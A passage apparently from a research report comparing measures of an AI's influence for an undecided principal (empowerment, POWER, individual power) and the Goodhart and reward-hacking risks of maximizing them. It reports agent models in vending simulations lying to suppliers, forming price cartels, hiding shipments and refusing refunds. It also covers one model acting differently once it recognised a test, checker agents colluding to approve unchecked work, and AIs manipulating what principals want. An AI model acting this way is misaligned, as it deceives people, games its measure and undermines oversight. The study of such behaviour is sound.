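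The guarantee covers fewer cases than one might expect, because "whatever they want" includes very strange wishes. A dominates C for the principal's four goals, but not for somebody who wants one of the patterns. Nor does A dominate doing nothing for somebody who wants the "nothing" outcome, since they get it 60% of the time by doing nothing and 50% of the time with A. Oberman's order therefore ranks no pair in the three-holdings example. It would rank one if the principal could also fail on purpose, because a principal with A could then match what doing nothing offers by trying four times in five and otherwise giving up, which would succeed 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the time.

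The rule can also fail for individual power when people make mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's example of an error-prone person, increasing the person's options from eight to 64 enlarges the set of possible futures but lowers their individual power from 1.34 bits to 0.

### From individual power to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) made the most direct comparison between two of the measures in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation.

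Suppose a person has one of N possible goals and acts on it. An observer knows the list, thinks each goal equally likely, and watches what happens. Goal revelation is how much the observer learns, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing:

Rev(s) = I(G; path) = H(G) − H(G | path)

Here G is the goal and the path is the sequence of states that follows s. If a taxi's passengers are equally likely to ask for any of eight destinations, a trip reveals 3 bits about the request when the driver always goes where asked, and none when the driver takes everyone to the airport.

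Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor(s) ≤ Rev(s) ≤ I(actions → path) ≤ E(s)

where E(s) is empowerment. They calculate empowerment over the whole path, for a person who can react to events along the way, so it is at least as large as the version defined earlier.

The right-hand inequality holds because empowerment is the most influence that any behaviour could have on the path, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those possibilities. The arrow marks a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of actions on later states. The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the actions it leads to. The goal doesn't explain any remaining influence, such as the effect of acting at random.

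Individual power sets the floor. Let c be the person's average chance of attaining their goal, and suppose that no path fulfils two goals. An observer who always guesses the goal that the path fulfilled will be right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain when someone guesses that well, which gives

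floor = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. If c is below 1/N, the floor is 0. With ζ = 1, c equals 2 to the power of individual power, divided by N, so the floor rises whenever individual power does. (With a larger ζ, the same calculation gives a lower floor, which is still valid.)

For holding A, N is 4 and c is ½, so the floor is 2 − 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 bits. Half of all attempts reveal the goal exactly and the rest reveal nothing, so goal revelation is 1 bit, the same as A's empowerment. With C, the principal cannot attain any of the four goals and has no reason to act differently for different goals. If the principal acts the same way for all four, the floor and goal revelation are both 0, while empowerment is 4 bits.

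A high score on one measure in the chain therefore guarantees something about the measures to its right, but nothing about those to its left. For example, an AI that raises individual power also raises the minimum amount of goal revelation, but an AI that raises empowerment may raise neither.

### A board of switches and a pair of swapped buttons

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate the gap between empowerment and goal attainment with an example. A person with three moves is in a hub that has four doors and a board of seven switches. Entering any one of the four rooms is a possible goal, and nobody cares about the switches. A robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

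If the switches work, the person can flip one of seven or wait at each move. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third move, or never enter one, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore turn on the switches and leave every goal out of reach, even though the person could reach any of them with certainty if the doors worked. With 63 switches and ten moves, the gap grows to 60 bits for the switches against about 5.4 for the doors. The real world has far more details that, like the switches, can be changed but don't matter to people, such as the position of each speck of dust in a room they want clean.

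The doors give more individual power than the switches only because the list of goals leaves out the switches. One of Heitzig and Potham's suggestions was to make every state of the world a goal. The person could then reach 64 settings of the board within three moves, for 6 bits of individual power if delay doesn't matter. With the doors they could reach only the hub and four rooms, for 2.3 bits. Individual power would then wrongly rank the switches above the doors, as empowerment does.

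In the other case, a person has two possible goals and a button for each. Each button brings about its goal 90% of the time, and all failures look the same. Somebody then swaps the wiring so that each button brings about the other goal, but the person keeps pressing the button they believe is right. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much about the person's goal from the result. The person's success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

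Empowerment and POWER are also unaffected by the swap. Both measure what the person could achieve by choosing the best button, and the swap doesn't change that. Individual power does change, because it includes a model of how the person would behave. How much this matters depends on how quickly people learn. Someone who asks for coffee and gets tea will press the other button tomorrow, but someone who makes a choice only once, such as where to emigrate, may not get a second attempt.

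Records of real use could help to catch a problem like this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower limit on goal revelation that needs only two figures. One is p, the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing. The other is q, the average share of all listed goals that a session happens to fulfil. The limit is

Rev ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose there are ten goals, each session fulfils one on average, and people get what they wanted 90% of the time. Goal revelation is then at least 2.5 bits out of a possible 3.3. If people never got what they wanted, the lower bound would still be 0.15 bits, because consistent failure is also informative. Users of the formula therefore have to check that p, the rate at which people get what they wanted, is larger than q, the average share of goals a session fulfils. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend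 goal revelation for monitoring a system but advise against training on it, because rewarding a system on the measure would corrupt the measure.

POWER and empowerment can also conflict. Oberman points out that a state where rewards arrive regardless of what the agent does has high POWER, although the agent controls nothing. If nearly every goal in the distribution rewards good health, a healthy person who cannot change anything about their life has a POWER close to 1 and an empowerment of 0 bits.

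### Agreement in random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the switches and the buttons to make the measures disagree. To compare the measures without such a design, they generated 1,000 environments with 50 positions each. In each position, a person has eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities. The person's goal can be any of these outcomes, and they always take the action most likely to achieve it.

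The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 positions. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Complete knowledge of the goal would be 2.32 bits. Chance in the outcomes accounted for most of what the observer failed to learn, 1.69 bits. Another 0.14 bits were lost because some goals led to the same action in a third of the positions.

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of positions that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The floor rises with individual power here, so the two measures rank positions identically.

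| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Same best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and individual power | 0.62 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and individual power | 0.58 | 79% | not reported |

The measures agreed on the best position about half the time, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare to a coin flip. The comparison understates the agreement, because two unrelated measures would pick the same position out of 50 only 2% of the time. When the measures picked different positions, each pick usually still ranked near the top on the other measure. The position with the most individual power averaged the 96th percentile for goal revelation, roughly second or third best out of 50, and the position with the most goal revelation averaged the 98th percentile for empowerment.

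The simulation did not include POWER, but its results also apply to one version of POWER. If the five outcomes are equally likely to be the goal and each is worth 1, POWER is the average chance of success, c. Individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂(5c), which ranks positions in the same order as c. Empowerment therefore has the same correlation, 0.58, with this version of POWER and with average attainable utility over the five goals.

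Agreement fell as the environments grew. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and 12 actions, and the correlation between goal revelation and individual power fell from 0.69 to 0.56. Real choices involve far more than eight outcomes, and it is unclear from three small sizes whether the decline continues or levels off in larger environments.

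Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their set-up favours agreement between the measures. Every outcome is a goal, so it has nothing like the board of switches, and no buttons have been swapped. They note that adding either feature could reduce the agreement to zero.

Other simplifications probably push in the same direction. The environments last one step, so the horizon and discount rate can't cause a conflict. Individual power uses ζ = 1, although its axioms require a larger value. The person also makes no mistakes. Heitzig and Potham prove that in one-step settings like this one, individual power with ζ = 1 is never lower than empowerment if the person is fully rational, but they note that this fails for people who make mistakes. For example, if each of eight options reliably produces its own outcome but the person picks the one they want only 56% of the time, empowerment is still 3 bits,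 while individual power is log₂(8 × 0.56), or about 2.2.

### Preparing before the goal is known

Rankings matter to an undecided principal only if they predict how well the principal will do later. The natural test is to let an agent gather resources before it knows its goal, then draw a goal and measure how well the agent achieves it. Several experiments do roughly this, but none compares the measures in the table.

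Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, let a simulated robot rearrange a world of blocks before it received any task. The robot looked for the arrangement s with the lowest expected cost:

cost(s) = Σ P(task) × (cost of completing the task from s)

The sum covered 20 to 25 equally likely tasks, such as moving a certain block to the red region. The researchers drew sequences of ten tasks and gave them to the robot one at a time, for 32,000 tasks in all. Without preparation, a robot that planned only for the current task averaged 827.8 per task, where lower is better. Preparation reduced this to 779.0, mostly by clearing blocks out of the way. A robot that prepared and also considered possible future tasks while it worked averaged 735.9, 11% less than the robot that did neither.

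Expected cost over possible tasks is POWER with the sign reversed, so the experiment is evidence that maximizing POWER helps when the distribution of goals is right. But the robot's cost estimator had learned from the same distribution that the tasks later came from, an advantage that an AI with an undecided principal lacks. The researchers also did not count the cost of the preparation. According to *Courteous Anticipation* (2026), a follow-up on several robots sharing a space, a robot that prepares only for its own future tasks may raise the total cost for everyone. The paper's remedy is to add up the expected costs of all the robots.

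Language-model agents can prepare without a list of tasks. In *PREPING* (2026), an agent invents practice tasks, attempts them and keeps notes on what worked. On three benchmarks, this did better than other ways of building notes before any real task was available. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with an automatic index of all the documents in an environment, and with an agent that could choose its own way to prepare, using a library that included the other two methods. A weaker model then attempted tasks that the preparing agents had never seen.

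| Later tasks | No preparation | Document index | Practice tasks | Agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 100,195 documents | 0.197 | 0.471 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Answering questions from office files | 0.549 | 0.535 | 0.609 | 0.615 |
| Working with a law firm's files | 0.260 | 0.227 | 0.299 | 0.366 |
| Analysing data | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.464 | 0.529 |
| Banking, law and consulting work | 0.183 | 0.221 | 0.231 | 0.233 |
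| Using apps | 0.576 | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.665 |

The numbers are average scores between 0 and 1. Preparation improved the score in 21 of the 24 comparisons against no preparation, including those for a version of the agent without the library. The document index resembles holding B, since it was by far the best preparation for searching a huge collection but worse than no preparation in three other environments. Practice is more like holding A, because it helped in every environment but was never the best preparation. The agent that chose its own preparation did at least slightly better than practice in all six environments, but it didn't pick the index where the index would have helped most.

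More resources did not reliably improve results. Samuel and colleagues varied the preparation budget from $1 to $50 in three of the environments, and scores rose steadily only for the law firm's files and only for the agents that chose their own methods. Reading more files didn't predict better results either. In one case, an incomplete guide led the later model to general pricing documents instead of the two files it needed. A measure that counts every extra resource as a gain would have scored that guide as an improvement.

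These agents gathered notes, indexes and scripts, not money or influence. Each environment also had its own kind of task, so the study does not show whether the same preparation can serve very different purposes. No published experiment appears to have scored the same holdings by several of the measures in the table and then drawn a goal to see which score predicted success.

Song and colleagues linked empowerment to success in simple games, web browsing and tasks with software tools. They changed the agents more than the positions, for example by giving an agent a longer memory or letting it reason before it acted. Their result therefore suggests that abler agents score higher on both empowerment and success, but it leaves open whether empowerment would identify the right holding for a given agent.

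In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a later version of their work on users and bystanders, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) trained assistants in 400 randomly generated layouts, either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. When assistants could only push boxes, they reduced the bystander's control in 43% and 49% of layouts, respectively. When they could move any box and also freeze the bystander, the figures were 27% and 96%. Goal inference is not a neutral measure, but the comparison suggests that the choice of aim matters more as an assistant gains more ways to act. A test of neutral measures on weak agents might therefore find more agreement than a test on strong ones.

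### What would show that the disagreement matters

A useful experiment would start with options like those an AI might face, such as different ways to invest a family's savings over ten years. Researchers would select the option that scores highest on each measure. They would then draw goals from surveys of what people come to want, and record how well a person with each goal could achieve it from each selected option.

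Comparisons of the measures should include success rates for each goal, because a rank correlation can hide important differences. Fifty positions form 1,225 pairs, so two measures that disagree only about which of the top two positions is better have a rank correlation of 0.998. But if those two positions are like A and B, an AI using one measure would give people with goals 3 and 4 an even chance of success, while an AI using the other would give them no chance.

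The disagreement would be small in practice if, for nearly every goal, the options that different measures rank highest led to success rates within a few percentage points of each other. This would also have to hold with thousands of options instead of dozens, and after reasonable changes to the list of outcomes. The disagreement would be large if some measures regularly gave the top rank to options that left a common human goal almost out of reach, as empowerment does when it ranks C highest.

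The experiment should also record what it costs people to exchange their chosen option for another once they know their goal. If they could do so cheaply, a poor choice would do little harm. But at the invented prices in the money example, it would do considerable harm, because C sells for less than a third of the price of B.

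## What happens when an AI maximizes a proxy for influence

Even if every measure ranked an AI's options the same way, maximizing any one measure could still go wrong, because a proxy can stop tracking influence once an AI targets it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

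The regressional kind comes from random error in the measure, which makes a high score partly luck. Suppose an AI buys companies for its principal based on appraisals. True values follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and appraisal errors follow one with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A company appraised at 130 is then worth 115 on average, because half of the 30 points above the mean is error. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is mild. The company with the highest appraisal is still usually one of the best, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an agent can correct for the error with Bayes' rule.

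The effect is worse when large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are more frequent than extreme true values, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. For example, suppose that a misplaced decimal point makes one appraisal in 1,000 ten times too high, while true values differ by much less than a factor of ten. An AI that compares ten companies will almost always buy the best one. If it compares 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one appraisal contains the mistake, so the AI will probably buy an ordinary company. If it compares 10,000, about ten appraisals will contain the mistake, and the AI will buy the best of those ten companies, so it does no better than if it had compared only ten.

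Extremal Goodhart effects occur when optimization pushes the world into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. At the levels seen so far, more computing power has generally let a country do more. An AI that kept adding chips until data centres used most of the electricity and water would leave its principal with vast computing power but little ability to do anything else. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they can appear suddenly as a system grows more powerful.

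The causal kind arises when the AI intervenes on something that was correlated with the goal but didn't cause it. An AI might estimate its principal's POWER from records in which people with large houses went on to achieve more of their aims. If good health and education explain both the houses and the success, buying the principal a larger house will raise the estimate but do little to help them achieve their aims.

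The fourth kind is adversarial and requires another agent who knows about the measure. If a seller learns that an AI buys whatever adds most to its principal's empowerment, the seller can attach coloured labels to holding B and charge more for it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

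An AI can also deliberately manipulate the measure it is maximizing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied how the true quality of a model's answers changes as the model optimizes harder against a learned score. The paper does not cover deliberate manipulation because the models it tested were too weak to attempt it. It warns that the patterns it found may not hold once models can.

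### Why no proxy is safe for every goal

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an agent can raise a proxy without any risk of lowering the true reward. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. J₁(π) is the expected reward that policy π collects under one reward function, and J₂(π) is what it collects under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

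J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the first reward and lowers the second. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is trivial or both rank the policies in the same order.

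The three-holdings example shows why. Suppose the proxy is the average chance of success over the four goals and the true goal is goal 1. B is a best choice by both standards and C is the worst by both, so every other option can be compared with a lottery between B and C. By the proxy, doing nothing scores 0.4, the same as a lottery with an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of C. For goal 1, doing nothing is only as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of B. A lottery with a 60% chance of B lies between these two. An AI that did nothing instead of taking that lottery would raise its proxy score from 0.3 to 0.4 but cut the principal's chance of achieving goal 1 from 60% to 40%.

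Whenever two reward functions place an option at different points on the scale, some lottery in between exposes the disagreement. The only way to avoid this is for them to agree about every option. (An agent that follows the same rule at every step cannot always toss a coin between two whole plans. Skalse and colleagues extend the proof to such agents by using the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state.)

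This rules out a single safe proxy for an undecided principal. Any measure of influence can act as a reward function if the AI is rewarded with the score of each state it reaches. If the measure is not trivial and is unhackable with respect to both goal 1 and goal 3, it must rank policies exactly as each of them does. Goals 1 and 3 would then have to rank policies identically, and they don't.

Even in a complete market, more money is better for every goal only when the sums are fixed. Once the AI can gamble, different goals call for different plans, as they did for the patient and the donor facing the same 60% bet.

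Restricting the policies weakens the result only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to maximizing the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. It stops applying when the AI must choose from a finite list of policies. For almost any such list, every reward function has some non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this second theorem, which fails for some very simple lists. With only two policies, an unhackable proxy that ranks one above the other must rank them in the same order as the goal does, which makes it equivalent to the goal.

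The guarantee is that each goal has some safe proxy, not that one proxy is safe for all of them. Suppose the AI must pick one of its four options, with no lotteries. The average chance of success is now safe for goal 1, but it still conflicts with goal 3, because it ranks B above doing nothing. A measure that conflicts with none of the four goals has to tie A, B and doing nothing, because goals 1 and 3 rank A and B in opposite orders, and also B and doing nothing. Unless it ties all four options, it therefore puts C last. It cannot even rank A above doing nothing, although A is better for every goal. An AI could use such a measure to rule out C, but not to decide what to acquire.

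Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every reversal, however small or unlikely, and it treats a low score for a good outcome as seriously as a high score for a bad one. Some reversals never matter, since a robot learning to wash dishes won't stumble on a solution to climate change. They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size, or weighting each by how likely the AI is to encounter it. They also report that Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. In some earlier experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so a principal who watched only the early stages would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

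### Maximizing a bank balance

The most detailed recent evidence about AI agents that pursue money comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, stocks the machine and deals with complaints, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Under its instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

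Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares recent models. The balances are averages over solo runs, and the conduct comes from both versions.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, and kept goods that nobody had charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
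| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and made hiding duplicate shipments a policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. This helped the bank balance just as an honest bargain would have, and each refused refund also left more money in the account.

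The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes how one cartel broke down in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. The models were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Claude Opus 5 then matched the price, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. The management sent the same noncommittal reply to every message and never intervened.

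Sometimes an AI pursuing money also sought control over others. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Nobody had asked it to seek influence over competitors, but influence was useful for earning more, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted.

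But the table does not show that a money target makes misconduct inevitable, since the model that earned most told no lies. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite pattern within one family of models, where the newer model behaved better but earned less than earlier versions. The same instruction produced honest and dishonest traders, so much of the difference must come from how developers trained each model. The measure alone therefore does not determine what an AI will do to raise it, and a principal can infer little about the next model from one model's good record.

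The simulations may also misrepresent how models behave outside them. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came twelfth. Other models that recognise a test might behave better in it than they would elsewhere.

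Real markets have so far been much harder for AI agents. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were losing money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they had made 12 sales. AIs that cannot yet sell much don't provide a severe test of money as a target, but losses carry their own risks. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of AI-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that the pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose and how often, and that the tools available to a struggling business were often harmful, such as activities on the dark web.

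### Maximizing options

Tests of agents that maximize options are smaller. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to raise a person's individual power in a small grid world, where a locked door separated the person from the rest of the grid. Every open square was a possible goal, and the robot did not know which one the person wanted. The researchers repeated the training five times from different random starting points, and each time the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way.

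This result is encouraging, especially the last step, since the assistant in an earlier experiment had blocked a tunnel to preserve its leader's options. However, the set-up gave the measure little chance to fail. The list of goals contained exactly the squares that mattered, and the grid was small enough for the robot to store a separate estimate for each situation. The robot had no board of irrelevant switches to turn on and, with only one person present, no bystander to trap, as Yang and colleagues' assistants had done. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistants worked with real programmers, but they maximized the predictability of a block of code, not a long-run total. Nobody has yet reported what a highly capable AI does when it maximizes somebody's options over a long period in a rich environment.

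### The dangers of stockpiling

An AI that gathers resources for later use can fail in ways that an AI with an immediate task cannot. The simplest is that it never uses them. If a fortune grows by 5% a year, waiting another year always scores higher on a measure of wealth than spending, even after forty years, when 100 has become 704. Byrnes raised the same problem for empowerment, and Cannell proposed a deadline in response.

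Measuring what the AI holds does not show whether it will ever release that wealth, because the account balance is the same either way. Measuring individual power does show this, because the person's score falls if the AI would refuse every request, provided that the AI predicts its own refusals honestly.

A deadline can cause a different failure. Vending-Bench counts only cash, so a model that spends $100 on stock in the last days of the year loses $100 by that measure, even if the stock would bring in $200 the following week. The highest-scoring plan is to let the shelves empty and neglect suppliers and customers as the year ends. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar test with 20 machines and 180 days, adds the cost of unsold stock to the cash, which removes the incentive to run down stock. It still gives no value to a good reputation on the last day. An AI that maximizes a principal's resources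 for a fixed date will likewise neglect relationships that the principal needs afterward.

Discounting can create the same false urgency without a set date. Suppose an AI can build a large industry in one year with a 10% risk of an irreversible disaster, or in ten years with a 1% risk. If it discounts by 3% a year, the fast plan is worth 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.87 and the slow one is worth 0.99 × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.73, so it will choose the fast plan. But either plan would finish in time for a principal who takes 20 years to decide, and that principal would prefer a 99% chance of avoiding disaster to a 90% chance. The AI would choose the slow plan only if it discounted by less than about 1.1% a year.

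The AI may also destroy whatever the measure leaves out. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a house-cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot's reward covers only the attic and bedroom, raising the reward never makes the owner worse off. If it covers only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner prefers the reverse. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out of the reward if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. An undecided principal cannot be sure of this, because they do not yet know what matters to them.

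Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that count only some of the things people care about. Under certain assumptions, including that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, optimizing such a proxy can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. For example, an AI that counts only money may sell its principal's woodland one hectare at a time. The principal hardly misses the first hectare, but selling the last leaves them with no woodland. The AI treats the two sales alike if they bring the same price.

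Finally, an AI may find it easier to change its principal's goal than to prepare for it. Suppose it judges holdings by how well they serve the goals that the principal is likely to adopt. In the three-holdings example, A and B both score 0.5 with equal weights. If the AI expects that it can raise the probability of the principal adopting goal 1 or goal 2 to 80%, B scores 0.8. The AI will then acquire B and start persuading the principal. The principal will get what they want, and may never learn that they would otherwise have wanted something else. Undecided people are particularly exposed to this because they have no settled view to help them resist.

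If a measure uses fixed weights, such as equal weights for every goal on the list, an AI does not raise its score by changing its principal's mind. This is an advantage of neutrality, and the AI loses part of it once it starts to learn its principal's goals.

Fixed weights do not remove every reason for an AI to manipulate people. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make those people's goals harder to attain. In a village where each household will help build a flood wall only if it expects the others to help, the AI could falsely tell every household that the others had already promised. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI predicts.

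### Maximizing less

Heitzig and Potham's main protection against flaws in their own measure is soft maximization, in which the AI takes action a with a probability proportional to

2^(β Q(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that the AI expects after the action, and β (beta) sets how hard it maximizes. If β is 0, the AI picks at random, and if β is very large, it almost always takes the best-scoring action. They describe β as a trade-off. A low value leads to more actions that disempower people according to the measure, and a high value leads to more actions that only seem to empower them.

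The table applies the rule to the three-holdings example, using two sets of scores from earlier sections as Q. Empowerment gives C too high a score. Individual power ranks C joint last when the 16 patterns count as one goal.

| β | Chance of acquiring C, using empowerment | Chance of acquiring C, using individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 24% |
| 1 | 74% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 3% |

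Heitzig and Potham raised β to 5 by the end of training in their grid world. At that value, an AI can make effective use of a good measure but has almost no protection against a bad one. Lowering β to 0.2 gives some protection, but the AI would then hardly be trying to help its principal. Soft maximization therefore guards best against small errors, when a harmful action scores a fraction of a bit too high.

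The AI's behavior also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If one action gives the principal 1 bit and 1,000 slightly different useless actions give 0 bits, an AI with a β of 5 takes the useful action only 3% of the time. If the useless variants counted as one action, that figure would be 97%.

### Quantilizing, caps and floors

Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimization by sampling from a base distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what human trustees do. A quantilizer ranks the actions in this distribution by the measure and picks at random from the top fraction q. It is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. If one trustee in 10,000 does something disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most 1%. Typical actions are also less likely to cause extremal Goodhart effects, because they stay within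 the range of human experience.

Suppose that in the base distribution, 50% of buyers acquire A, 40% acquire B and 10% acquire C, and that C gives the most empowerment. A maximizer that ranks by empowerment always acquires C, while a quantilizer with q at 50% acquires it 20% of the time. With q at 10%, the quantilizer also always acquires C. Repeated decisions also weaken the protection that quantilizing gives, since an AI that runs a 1% risk of disaster on each of 100 separate decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

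A quantilizer that imitates the best 1% of human trustees will do well among humans, but it will fall behind a rival that maximizes without limits. Christiano's argument depends on humans gathering influence about as effectively as an unaligned AI does. An AI that deliberately stays within ordinary behaviour cannot guarantee this unless everybody accepts the same limits.

The designer could also cap the total, for example by telling the AI to stop once it has gathered a million. This prevents endless accumulation but doesn't limit the effort the AI puts into reaching the cap. If honest trading has a 95% chance of reaching a million and a cartel has a 99% chance, an AI that maximizes its chance of reaching the cap will form the cartel. The designer could accept any plan with at least a 95% chance, but the AI would then be indifferent between the two. Someone also has to choose the cap. A million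 might be far more than is needed by someone who wants a quiet valley, and negligible to someone who wants as many happy lives as possible.

Heitzig and Potham mention that, instead of maximizing people's long-term power, an AI could pursue some other objective on condition that this power never falls below its starting level. They note that this floor may be impossible to maintain, for instance when every available action reduces somebody's power. Where it is possible, the AI has no reason to search for extreme ways of raising the measure, which removes much of the pressure behind Goodhart effects. An AI with an undecided principal would still need an objective to pursue above the floor, and the floor would protect only what the measure covers.

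### Revising the measure

A principal could also correct the measure as they learn what they want, so that early mistakes do not accumulate. Heitzig and Potham's intermediate proposal, in which likelier goals gain weight as the AI learns about people, would do this. The speed of updating determines where the AI falls between one that simply empowers people and one that works as an ordinary assistant. Faster learning corrects the list of goals sooner, but it gives the AI more to gain by influencing what people want.

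One way to keep the benefit without the incentive is to separate the AI that advises the principal from the AI that gathers resources, and score the second on weights that neither AI can affect. The principal would have to rely on outside people or systems to set those weights, and would lose the use of some of what their own AI knows about them.

Changing the measure an AI is rewarded on may not change its behaviour straight away. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of AI agents assigned to check each other's work, under a rule they could not satisfy and a reward that favoured approval. The agents learned to approve work without checking it. Many pairs kept doing so after Cahyono told them the reward had stopped, and adding a penalty had no significant effect. Erasing their memories ended the practice in every case, but partial memories often sustained it. Fixing the flaw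 that had made honest checking impossible also ended it immediately.

An AI that spent years under a crude money target could similarly have notes, contracts and habits that outlast the target. A principal who revises the measure should therefore also check what the AI has written for its own use and fix whatever rewarded the bad behaviour. They can't find these problems from the total alone. In the vending simulations, Andon Labs found the invented quotes and refused refunds by reading the models' emails, notes and reasoning, because the balance didn't show them.
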